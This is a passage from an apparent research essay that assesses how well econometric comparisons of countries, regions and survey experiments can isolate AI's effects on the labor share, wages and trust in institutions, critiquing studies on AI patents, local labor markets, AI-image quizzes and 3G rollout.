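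Blocking ChatGPT does not keep people from using it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to scientific papers posted online. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. Researchers in those countries may have needed more help with English, but even among Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was higher in the restricted ones. Scientists are probably better than most people at getting around a block, so the figures may not apply to everyone.

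Countries that adopt AI late also leave the comparison group once they adopt it. If the last ones to adopt are unusually poor or isolated, the remaining group becomes a worse comparison every year. *Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption* (2026) proposes a method for comparison groups that shrink this way, with simulations in which the share of places that never adopt ranges from half to none. The method might help with a technology that spreads slowly and unevenly, but ChatGPT reached most of the world within months.

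Even if suitable countries existed, a close match before AI would not be enough to isolate AI's effect. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) shows how a good match can mislead, using the 2012 sanctions that cut Iran off from European oil buyers and the international banking network. A synthetic Iran made from other developing countries matched Iran's income per person to within about 1.4% before the sanctions. Afterwards, Iran's income per person was 12% below the synthetic figure until 2015 and about 8% below it in later years.

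But the world oil price fell by more than half after 2014, and Iran relied on oil far more than its synthetic version did. Oil had brought in the equivalent of 23% of Iran's GDP, and at most 17% in any of the countries available for comparison. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so no choice of weights could have matched Iran's reliance on oil. The mismatch did not show while oil prices and incomes were rising together. When Spruk adjusted for oil, the 12% loss remained but the lasting loss disappeared, and he concluded that these countries cannot be used to estimate the long-run effect.

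AI's long-run effects on national economies would be at least as hard to isolate. The pandemic, the 2022 energy crisis and the rise in interest rates affected countries unequally, just before or while generative AI spread. The United States is also an extreme case because it has most of the leading AI companies and their profits. A mixture of other countries may match its labor share for twenty years and still respond quite differently to a boom in technology stocks.

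Finally, AI's effects cross borders. People in a country that banned AI completely would still buy software written with it, compete with foreign firms that use it, and read what it produces on worldwide platforms. If the country's exporters lost business to those firms, wages there might fall because of AI that nobody in the country was using. Even a perfect ban would show only what happens to one country that goes without AI while the others keep it, whereas gradual disempowerment is a claim about what happens when nearly all countries adopt it.

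## Comparing countries and regions

Almost every country now uses AI, but some use it far more than others. If AI lowers the labor share, the share should fall further where AI has spread further. A pandemic or a worldwide drop in computer prices affects both heavy and light users, and difference-in-differences removes the part of the effect that is common to both. Places also differ in their industries, unions and labor laws, so a comparison could in principle show whether the same technology harms workers less where firms find it harder to dismiss them. But those differences also affect wages and trust directly, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate.

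### AI patents and the labor share in Europe

The best regional evidence on the labor share uses data from before ChatGPT. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) collected data on 273 regions from 2000 to 2017 and used 262 in their main estimates. (Their later summary for a general audience gives 238.) For each region, they added up patent applications in AI fields such as machine learning and speech recognition into a stock that loses 15% of its value each year. The labor share averaged 52%.

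Slightly simplified, their equation is

ln Sᵣₜ = αᵣ + λₜ + ρ ln Sᵣ,ₜ₋₁ + b₀ ln Kᵣₜ + b₁ ln Kᵣ,ₜ₋₁ + controls + εᵣₜ

Here Sᵣₜ is the labor share of region r in year t, and Kᵣₜ is its stock of AI patents per worker. The constants αᵣ and λₜ, for regions and years, work as they did in the equation for occupations and months. Last year's labor share is on the right because the share adjusts slowly, closing about a fifth of the remaining gap each year. The long-run effect is

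θ = (b₀ + b₁) / (1 − ρ)

The estimates of θ range from −0.005 to −0.016, so a 1% increase in AI patents per worker is associated with a 0.005% to 0.016% lower labor share. Minniti and colleagues describe this as a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% for each doubling of AI innovation, which approximates the effect of a doubling as 100 times the effect of a 1% increase. The exact change is 2^θ − 1, a fall of about 0.35% to 1.1%.

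The falls of 0.5% to 1.6% are percentages of the labor share, not percentage points, so a 1.6% fall from 52% is about 0.8 points. The summary, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026), mistakenly reports the falls in percentage points, which makes the effect look about twice as large.

Minniti and colleagues calculate that AI may have lowered the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points between 2000 and 2017. One can reproduce these figures by assuming that AI patents per worker grew by 10%, multiplying by θ and dividing by the labor share. But converting a percentage change into points requires multiplying by the labor share, which would give only 0.03 to 0.08 points. On the other hand, growth of 10% seems low for seventeen years in which AI patenting rose steadily. If AI patents per worker had doubled, the labor share would have fallen by roughly 0.2 to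 0.6 points. The 2024 working paper, *Unslicing the pie*, put the total at 0.20 to 0.46 points. All of these figures are below one point, and Venturini, in *AI Innovation and the Labour Share*, calls the effect so far "quantitatively modest".

After 2010, the share of income going to workers with more education fell slightly more than the share going to those with the least. Lower wages seem to be the reason, since the more educated groups' share of jobs did not change. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI innovation reduced the cost of high-skilled relative to low-skilled labor by nearly 7%, mostly in countries that specialize in AI. This fits the idea that AI competes with office workers. But a patent shows only where a company invented something, and a firm in Munich might patent software that replaces clerks in Lisbon.

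#### Could a falling labor share cause AI patents?

Firms that keep more of their income as profit have more money to spend on research, so a region might produce more AI patents as its labor share fell, even if AI had no effect on pay. Minniti and colleagues partly addressed this by including earlier values of both the labor share and AI patents, and they got similar results when they went back three or five years instead of one. They also controlled for research spending, the most obvious route from profits to patents, and the estimate hardly changed.

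The study's most persuasive evidence is that patents in older computing and communications technology were associated with a higher labor share. If high profits were simply paying for more research of every kind, those patents should show the same negative relationship as AI patents. However, the result for non-AI patents as a whole changed from positive to negative after controlling for manufacturing employment, which weakens this argument.

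Earlier values can't rule out a common cause that came before both the patents and the fall in the labor share. Minniti and colleagues did not use an instrument for AI patenting or run a placebo test, such as checking whether AI patents in the 2010s "predict" changes in the labor share in the 1990s.

Part of the negative relationship between AI and the labor share may come from how AI is measured. About half of the observations have less than one AI patent per million workers, and many have none. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Minniti and colleagues added one to each region's stock of AI patents before dividing by employment. In a region with no AI patents, the measure then falls whenever employment grows. Growing employment also goes with a higher labor share, so the measure and the labor share would be negatively related even without any AI. The estimated effect remained after controlling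 for employment growth, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

Still, the effect should be clearest in regions that produce a lot of AI, but over the full period it is not. Without other controls, the estimate is −0.013 for all regions, −0.007 for the half with the most AI patents and +0.004 for the top quarter. The estimate for the top quarter is clearly negative only after 2010, at −0.024. A different formula for handling zeros gave −0.022 for the full period, but the standard error was 0.025, so the true effect could easily be zero. The European data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that AI innovation lowered the labor share, particularly in the 2010s.

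#### Older AI inside the "pre-AI" trend

If the estimate is right, AI caused some of the decline that people call "pre-AI". None of the patents involve generative AI, so the effect would come from older systems, such as image recognition and recommendation software. Anyone who projects the 2000–2017 trend forward would mistake that effect for part of the non-AI trend.

The effect on the labor share would be small. A fall of 0.31 points over seventeen years is less than 0.02 points a year, while the US labor share fell by about 0.35 points a year on the trend from 2000 to 2019. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* describes AI as "reinforcing and accelerating" the decline. AI may have contributed to it, but most of the decline must have had other causes.

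### Predicting AI use from a region's jobs

Few governments record AI use by city or district. Where they do, a comparison has the same problem as a comparison of firms, because a booming city may adopt more AI and raise wages for the same reason. A shift-share instrument, also called a Bartik instrument, is designed to avoid both difficulties. It predicts how much AI use should have grown in a place from the jobs that people there held years earlier:

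zᵣ = Σⱼ sᵣⱼ gⱼ

Here sᵣⱼ is the share of region r's jobs in industry or occupation j in some earlier year, and gⱼ is the national growth in AI use in j. In this invented example, AI use rises nationally by 30 percentage points in office work and 5 points in other work.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs, 2018 | 60% | 20% |
| Other jobs, 2018 | 40% | 80% |
| Predicted rise in AI use | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points |
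| Actual rise in AI use | 18 points | 10 points |
| Wage growth | 2% | 4% |

Wages grew two points less in region A, where AI use rose eight points more. Dividing the first gap by the second gives −0.25, so each extra point of AI use lowered wages by a quarter of a percent. Many studies have no figures for actual use and relate wages to the predicted rise instead. Either way, region A's prediction depends only on the 2018 job mix and on national growth, so it can't be high as a result of the region's firms prospering after 2018.

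But the 2018 job mix also predicts how strongly other shocks affect each region. Suppose higher interest rates cut office wages by 3% everywhere. Average wages then fall by 1.8% in region A and by 0.6% in region B. This difference accounts for 1.2 of the two points, and the calculation would attribute those 1.2 points to AI. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift showed in 2020 that using a shift-share instrument is equivalent to using the job shares themselves as instruments. The estimate is therefore valid only if the job mix affects wages solely through AI, which is hard to believe of a region with many office jobs.

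Another defence is that AI use grows at different rates across many industries, and that these differences are unrelated to other shocks, so the other shocks average out. This defence works better for a technology that is adopted in scattered industries than for one concentrated in a few kinds of office work.

#### Local labor markets in the United States

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to 722 US commuting zones, areas where most people live and work. The study covers 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and counts machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-driving warehouse vehicles as AI. Huang measured each zone's exposure from its job mix in 2010 and AI use in each American industry. The instrument combined the zone's job mix in 1990 with AI use in European industries, so that a boom specific to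 American industry would not affect it.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the share of working-age people with a job by about one percentage point and wages by 2.3%, relative to other zones. Huang controlled for industrial robots and Chinese imports, which had affected some of the same places, and got similar results after removing the most exposed zones, such as Silicon Valley.

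The effect is surprisingly large for the amount of AI involved. One standard deviation of exposure is about 0.13 percentage points in the share of firms using AI, averaged over the five technologies. Taken literally, one or two more AI-using firms per thousand eliminated almost one job for every hundred working-age people. Firms that use AI tend to be large, but that seems unlikely to fully explain the size of the effect. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill work, much like those from earlier automation, so the job mix may reflect older technology as well as AI.

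As a placebo test, Huang checked whether exposure to AI in 2010–2021 predicted changes in employment between 1980 and 2010. The relationship was not significant, which is reassuring, but the margins of error are wide. In two of the three versions of the test, they include an earlier effect as large as the later one.

#### Neighborhoods in Beijing

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared advertised wages in 1,383 neighborhoods within the city according to their exposure to generative AI in 2018. They assigned about five million job postings to neighborhoods and used five language models to rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. For each standard deviation of exposure, wages in 2023 and 2024 were about 13% lower than the earlier gap between neighborhoods would imply.

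Beijing's office districts also faced tighter government regulation of technology companies from 2021, pandemic disruption until 2023, and a slump in property prices that began in 2022. He and colleagues also used the 2018 job mix to measure each neighborhood's exposure to these events. Controlling for all three made the estimated effect of AI slightly larger. This check is useful, but its measures are crude. For example, the share of job postings in information technology is the only measure of a neighborhood's exposure to the regulatory crackdown.

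AI also does not explain the timing well. Wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021. The estimated loss shrank from 17.5% in 2023 to about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant. If chatbots were responsible, the loss should have grown in 2024, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and Chinese companies opened their own chatbots to the general public only from August 2023.

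He and colleagues also built a shift-share measure from each neighborhood's industries in 2018. It gave a wage loss of 0.436 log points, or about 35%, which they describe as close to their main estimate, although it is nearly three times as large. The measure also failed the test for parallel trends (p = 0.004), so they advise caution. Neighborhoods with the most exposed industries were already on a different path before ChatGPT, so the measure was probably capturing something besides AI.

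### Why some countries use more AI

Comparisons between countries are even less suited to isolating AI's effects, because adoption depends on many other things. *From Exposure to Adoption* gives the widest survey evidence for Europe, from interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI at work. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg, and was generally higher in the north and west than in the south and east.

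Wealth matters partly because rich countries have more of the work that AI can help with. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated the AI exposure of 141 countries from the jobs people do there. National income accounts for 77% of the variation in exposure, and the share of white-collar jobs accounts for 91%. White-collar jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Exposure also predicts how much people in each country use AI.

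Within Europe, a country's wealth seems to affect AI adoption mainly through computer use and skills. Workers in exposed occupations took up AI most readily in countries where many people use a computer for almost all of their work. Once *From Exposure to Adoption* accounts for computer use, output per worker does not help predict adoption, but workplace training and the amount of analysis and problem-solving in the average job still do. In exposed occupations, employees who had a say in how their workplace was run were also more likely to use AI, although this did not explain the differences between countries.

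Training systems, good management and digital infrastructure took decades to build, and they affect wages and productivity whether or not anyone uses AI. In a country that has them, wages and productivity may have been changing at a different rate than elsewhere long before ChatGPT, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

#### A trap for studies of trust

Comparisons of trust in institutions are especially vulnerable to distortion by earlier trends. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were among the few democracies where trust in parliament rose before 2020, and northern and western Europe later adopted AI fastest. Comparing countries with heavy and light AI use could therefore mean comparing countries where trust was already rising with countries where it was falling.

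Suppose that, without AI, trust would rise by 0.2 points a year in one country and fall by 0.3 points a year in another. Suppose also that AI lowers trust in both countries, but more in the first, which uses AI more.

| Change in trust over four years | High adoption | Low adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Effect of AI | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Observed | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Difference-in-differences gives −0.2 − (−1.4) = +1.2. AI appears to have raised trust by 1.2 points in the high-adoption country relative to the other, when it actually lowered trust by 0.8 points.

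A researcher could extend each country's earlier trend in trust and measure how far later data depart from it. But trust can't rise forever, and if it was about to level off in the high-adoption countries anyway, the researcher would wrongly attribute the slowdown to AI. Trust may also affect adoption, because people who trust their employers and regulators may be more willing to use a new tool at work. This kind of trust is different from trust in AI itself, which is lower in advanced economies than in developing ones, according to surveys cited by Murugan and colleagues.

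### Few countries, shared shocks and inconsistent measures

With 35 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so a study can easily miss a moderate relationship. The small number of countries also limits how many controls a study can include, so *From Exposure to Adoption* tests six national characteristics one at a time, after accounting for computer use. Testing six unrelated characteristics would produce at least one falsely significant result about a quarter of the time.

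Studying regions increases the number of observations, but they aren't independent, because regions of the same country share a government and often the same wage agreements. The year constants in the European patent study remove only changes that affected all of Europe equally, so changes specific to one country remain. In 2015, for example, Irish GDP rose by about a quarter, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. That lowered the measured labor share without taking anything from Irish workers. Minniti and colleagues attribute a larger loss of labor share to AI in Ireland than in any other country, and some of that loss may come from this change in the accounts.

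The researchers checked their adjustments and found that regions still moved together. This pattern disappeared when they let unobserved shocks affect each region with a different strength, and the estimated effect of AI remained negative, at −0.012 to −0.014. That gives their finding some support, but a method based on Europe-wide averages may not capture an event confined to one country.

A related weakness of shift-share studies is that their usual margins of error are too narrow, because places with similar jobs experience similar shocks even when they are far apart. In 2019, Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales assigned randomly generated shocks to industries and found that standard tests, which should have detected a false effect 5% of the time, did so up to 55% of the time. In their Beijing study, He and colleagues shuffled exposure among neighborhoods 500 times to test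 whether chance could explain their result, and only two shuffles gave a more extreme one. But shuffling neighborhoods individually separates those with similar industries, so it does not show how often a shock they share would produce the same gap.

AI can also affect a country that hardly uses it. Money sent home by workers in Russia amounts to 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, according to Murugan and colleagues. If AI reduced those workers' pay, their families would lose income, even though Tajikistan would count as a country with little AI in a comparison.

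Estimates of adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. *From Exposure to Adoption* compares its figure of 12% with a 2025 European Union survey, which implies that about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work. Another survey, with a question about "AI-powered tools", found 30%. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, so data collected a year apart may not be comparable either.

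Companies' own data cover more countries but are no more consistent. Anthropic reports Claude use per person, OpenAI has published only a ranking of countries, and Microsoft estimates the percentage of working-age people who use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Microsoft's country figures come largely from Windows users, with adjustments for phones and computer ownership. Murugan and colleagues found that the same increase in a country's exposure was associated with twelve times as much Claude use per person and with 19 percentage points more adoption on Microsoft's measure, and there is no obvious way to convert one result into the other.

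The amount of use may also be a poor measure of how much work AI replaces. Anthropic (2025) found that, for similar tasks, people in countries with low Claude use were more likely to hand over a whole task, while those in countries with high use more often worked through it with the model. In the American payroll data, young workers' job losses were associated with handing over tasks but not with working through them with AI. If that link is causal, some countries where AI replaces the most work could rank near the bottom in use per person.

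## Experiments and panel surveys on trust in institutions

Researchers can rank jobs by how much of the work AI could do, but nobody has a similar score for how much AI affects a person's trust in parliament or the courts. People can't accurately report their own exposure to AI, because they often see AI-made pictures and text without knowing it. Even someone who has never used a chatbot may read AI-written posts every day.

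Trust also changes quickly for reasons that have little to do with AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a US poll, found that the share of adults with high trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment fell from 25% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% over the same period, so someone who compared only these before-and-after figures might blame AI. But the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. The presidency changed hands in between, which explains these opposite shifts much better than AI does.

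Comparing AI users with other people can still make partisan swings in trust look like an effect of AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. If the two parties were equally large and everyone belonged to one of them, Democrats would make up about 55% of frequent users and 48% of everyone else. Even if AI had no effect on trust, the party swings would lower it by 6.8 points among frequent users and 3.0 points among the rest. A difference-in-differences estimate would then wrongly attribute a drop of almost four points to AI. Researchers can adjust for party only because pollsters ask about it.

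National events also affect trust in institutions. The Greek news site ot.gr (2026) reports that confidence in the national government fell from 32% to 24% in Greece between 2023 and 2025, while the average across 38 countries rose from 39% to 40%. The nearly unchanged average is some evidence against a large, general effect of AI on trust, although other changes could have offset such an effect.

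### A newspaper quiz about AI-made pictures

Random assignment controls for party, scandals and the economy at once, because they affect both groups alike. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 17,199 readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper, took one of two short quizzes in February and March 2025. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The control group saw real pictures and had to say where they were taken. Readers in the treatment group got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the control group.

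Among readers who took the AI quiz, concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations and trust in the news fell by 0.1. Trust also fell for public broadcasters, a tabloid, three social media platforms and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. For the newspaper, the drop was about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to one reader in 50 answering one point lower.

Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% in the first three days, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. Over five months, about 3% of subscribers in the treatment group cancelled, compared with 4% in the control group. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but affects a careful newspaper less than its rivals, so readers need it more even though they trust it less. The quiz may also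 have worked partly as an advertisement, since it showed readers that the newspaper knew which pictures were real.

The experiment tests the effect of making people more aware of AI fakes, which is different from the effect of living with fakes for years. Both groups lived in a country where AI-made pictures were already common, so comparing them can't show any effect those pictures had on everyone.

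Years of exposure could have a larger effect than a four-minute quiz if people are deceived repeatedly, or a smaller one if they learn which sources to rely on. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different, much smaller sample and found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. The survey provided weaker evidence about trust, because almost everyone in it gave *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the highest mark and the estimates for the other outlets were too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the original one.

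About 94% of the participants subscribed to the newspaper and roughly half were over 60, so the result may not apply to people who get their news from TikTok. The researchers also didn't ask about trust in parliament, the courts or the government.

### AI in government offices

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked about 1,200 people in Britain for their views of the government. Participants read short descriptions of three government tasks: processing taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing bail risks. For each task, they were randomly assigned to read either that people do the work or that AI does it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added one of three warnings: that the state would lose the staff and skills to manage without AI, that people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could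 see how it reached them.

When the description mentioned only benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. But participants' feeling that people were losing control over government decisions also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the warnings lowered trust below its level under human administration. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and about two thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

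The rise in trust comes partly from the wording of the questions. One of the two asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make it more efficient. No version warned about the faults of human officials, whose decisions can also be slow, obscure and hard to challenge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall after the warnings is specific to AI. It also measured reactions to hypothetical offices a few minutes after people had read about them.

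Surveys suggest the public already has milder versions of both reactions. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), more than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer expected governments to provide safeguards such as fairness and human oversight.

### Fear of losing work

AI could also reduce political trust by threatening people's jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, tested this with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who read that it would create them. They were also less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from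 reading about job losses and how much from reading about job creation.

Fear of being replaced by AI could lower people's trust in institutions even if AI hasn't replaced anyone. That drop would still count as part of AI's contribution, because people wouldn't have this fear without AI. A researcher who looked for falling trust only among people who had lost work to AI would miss this effect.

Surveys find the same connection but don't show what causes it. In data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries, Granulo and colleagues found that those who expected AI to replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". The link was strongest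 among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. But a generally pessimistic person might expect the worst from both AI and politicians, even if neither view affected the other.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can remove such permanent differences in outlook. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, used 29 waves of a British election survey from 2017 to 2024 to compare people who had studied different subjects, before and after ChatGPT's release. Some subjects, such as law, lead to occupations that are more exposed to AI. On two of three exposure measures, people from more exposed subjects came to support redistribution slightly more, by 0.02 to 0.03 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of exposure, though one of these two estimates was only marginally significant. The outcome closest to trust,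 the belief that ordinary people don't get a fair share of the nation's wealth, did not change significantly. Effects on voting were weak and inconsistent.

Older data make it harder to attribute distrust in AI-exposed occupations to generative AI. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* finds that workers in exposed occupations in 26 European countries were more likely to support radical right parties, and that declining political trust seems to account for part of the link. The interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Either older AI or something else about their jobs was already affecting these workers, and researchers who began collecting data in 2023 could easily mistake that for an effect of chatbots.

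### What twenty survey waves can add

If people who get their news from social media trust the government less, social media may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the government may have turned to social media. A single survey can't separate these possibilities. In *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) tried to separate them with 20 survey waves in the United States and Germany, two weeks apart, from May 2024 to February 2025. They did not ask about generative AI, but their results are relevant if AI is defined more broadly to include the recommender systems behind social media feeds.

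Their model first separates each person's usual level of trust and social media use from temporary departures from it. Let Tᵢₜ be how far person i's trust in wave t is above their own usual level, and Sᵢₜ the same for social media use. Leaving out traditional media, which the model also includes, the equations are

Sᵢₜ = a Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + b Tᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

Tᵢₜ = c Tᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + d Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

A negative b means that when people's trust falls below its usual level, their social media use tends to be higher at the next interview. A negative d means that higher social media use tends to come before lower trust. The equations compare people with themselves, so someone who has always distrusted institutions and always used Facebook doesn't affect the result.

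In Germany, lower trust was followed by higher social media use, and higher use by lower trust, but the first link was stronger. Borukhson and colleagues had expected the second to be stronger. The pattern was clearest over a few weeks and disappeared when interviews were three months or more apart. If distrust also leads people to chatbots, comparing chatbot users with other people would make AI look more harmful than it is.

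In the United States, Borukhson and colleagues found almost no significant relationships. They consider this a fairly robust null result, but only 419 Americans had answered at suitable intervals, compared with 1,649 Germans. With 419 people, the margin of error on a simple correlation is about 0.1 either way. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.07, which is medium-sized for this kind of model by the standard they cite.

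Even the German result is only an association. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the crisis might have led someone to lose trust in the government that month and turn to social media for news in December. The loss of trust would then have come before the change in media use without causing it. Borukhson and colleagues checked that the link between trust and media use stayed much the same from wave to wave, which makes a single event a less likely explanation, but they acknowledge that the model can't rule out causes that change over time.

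### The spread of 3G mobile internet

The best evidence that a communications technology lowered trust comes from 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video. Phone companies built these networks region by region over many years, so researchers could compare regions that had 3G with regions that didn't yet, a comparison they can't make for chatbots.

In this invented example, a scandal in 2012 lowers confidence in the national government by five percentage points everywhere, and the arrival of 3G lowers it by three.

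| Confidence in government | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (3G arrives in 2011) | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Region B (3G arrives in 2013) | 50% | 45% | 42% |

Between 2010 and 2012, confidence falls by eight points in region A and five in region B, so the estimated effect of 3G is −3 points. Between 2012 and 2014, region A becomes the comparison for region B. Region B loses three points and region A none, which gives −3 again. This second comparison works only if the effect in region A has stopped growing by then. The scandal drops out of both estimates because it affected both regions.

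Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, applied this idea to surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In simplified form, their equation is

Yᵢᵣₜ = αᵣ + λₜ + βGᵣₜ + controls + εᵢᵣₜ

Here Yᵢᵣₜ indicates whether person i in region r has confidence in the government in year t, and Gᵣₜ is the share of the region's population with 3G coverage. The results also held in a stricter version that gives each country its own constant for each year, which controls for national elections, scandals and recessions.

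In an average region, 39% of the population gained coverage over the decade. This increase in coverage lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who considered the government corrupt by 1.4 points. For a region that went from no coverage to full coverage, the implied fall in confidence would be about 6.4 points.

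Several checks support a causal reading. Confidence did not fall in regions before 3G arrived. 2G networks, which were mostly good for calls and texts, had no such negative effect. Nor did 3G change confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet. Guriev and colleagues also used lightning as an instrument, because frequent strikes make mobile networks more expensive to run and slow their spread. The instrument is imperfect because lightning can also disrupt the electricity supply, but it led to the same conclusion.

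The effect of 3G on confidence in government depended on what people could find online. Confidence fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it fell further where they controlled newspapers and television. In the few least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Known corruption cases raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. At least part of the loss of confidence therefore came from accurate information. False stories may have contributed too, but Guriev and colleagues had no data to test that systematically.

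Some of the 3G effect might count as an effect of AI under the broader definition, since 3G helped spread social media and their recommender systems. But 3G also let people browse news sites freely and exchange pictures and videos easily, and the study can't separate the effect of the algorithms from the effects of those other uses.

### What could replace a staggered rollout

OpenAI made ChatGPT available in most of the world at once, to anyone with an internet connection. If both regions in the example had received 3G in 2011, both would have lost eight points by 2012, and researchers could not have calculated how much of that loss came from 3G and how much from the scandal. People still differ in how much they use chatbots, but they choose how much to use them.

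Features inside existing products sometimes arrive more gradually. Google added AI summaries to search results in the United States in May 2024 and in Germany in March 2025. Many people see these summaries without having chosen to use AI, which makes the launches useful for studying its effects. But between those dates Americans elected a new president and the German coalition collapsed, which could also have affected trust in institutions. A launch that reached different regions of one country at different times would avoid this problem. Companies could even choose the order at random, as they already do when testing new features on some users.

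Local government may offer the closest match to the 3G rollout. If benefit offices in one country start using AI in different years, researchers could survey residents before and after each change. Comparing areas would help separate the effect of AI from that of national scandals, which affect every area. The offices that adopt first may be the best run or the most overloaded, so choosing the order by lottery would make the comparison much more convincing. Residents would also have to notice that something had changed.

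Another option is to randomize individuals' access to AI. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* reports an experiment in which one random group used ChatGPT for three text-based work tasks and another did the same tasks without it. The ChatGPT users did not feel more at risk of losing their jobs, and they became more positive about AI and less likely to want the government to restrict it. The experiment shows that randomizing access is practical, but three tasks are far too little exposure to change someone's view of parliament.

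A longer experiment would need a very large sample. Suppose researchers give free subscriptions to a random half of participants, and this raises the share who use a chatbot regularly by 30 percentage points. If regular use lowers the share of people who trust the government by two points, the difference between the groups is only 0.6 points. If 40% trusted the government to begin with, the researchers would need about 105,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asking everyone the same question beforehand might halve the number. In a study of social media, Hunt Allcott and colleagues instead paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Getting people to give up something they already use heavily changes their use more than offering them a little more of it.

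None of these individual experiments would measure the effect of living among other people who use AI, because someone who gives up chatbots will still see AI-made pictures and read AI-written campaign material.

### Whether lower trust is a loss of influence

Trust is an opinion about an institution and influence is the ability to change what it does, so one can rise while the other falls. In the British experiment, AI that provided better services raised trust but made people feel less in control. Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the danger that a government hands more and more decisions to AI while citizens enjoy the faster service, until officials can no longer take the work back. If this happened, surveys would show trust improving during the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

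As mobile internet spread, people learned more about corruption, lost confidence in their governments and, in Europe, voted against them. The expansion of 3G in Europe lowered governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. It is reasonable to distrust a corrupt government, and people exercise influence when they vote it out. But turnout also fell by two points, and populist parties were the only opposition parties to gain, which better information alone doesn't explain. People lose influence when they respond to lower trust by withdrawing from politics, as some participants who read about AI replacing jobs seemed inclined to do.

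People can also distrust institutions because they have already lost influence, or think they have. According to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), the characteristics most strongly associated with trust in government are partisanship and whether people feel they have a say in politics. This is a correlation, and people who trust the government for other reasons may assume that it listens to them. Still, if people are right that they have no say, it would be odd to count their distrust, rather than their lack of influence, as the harm.

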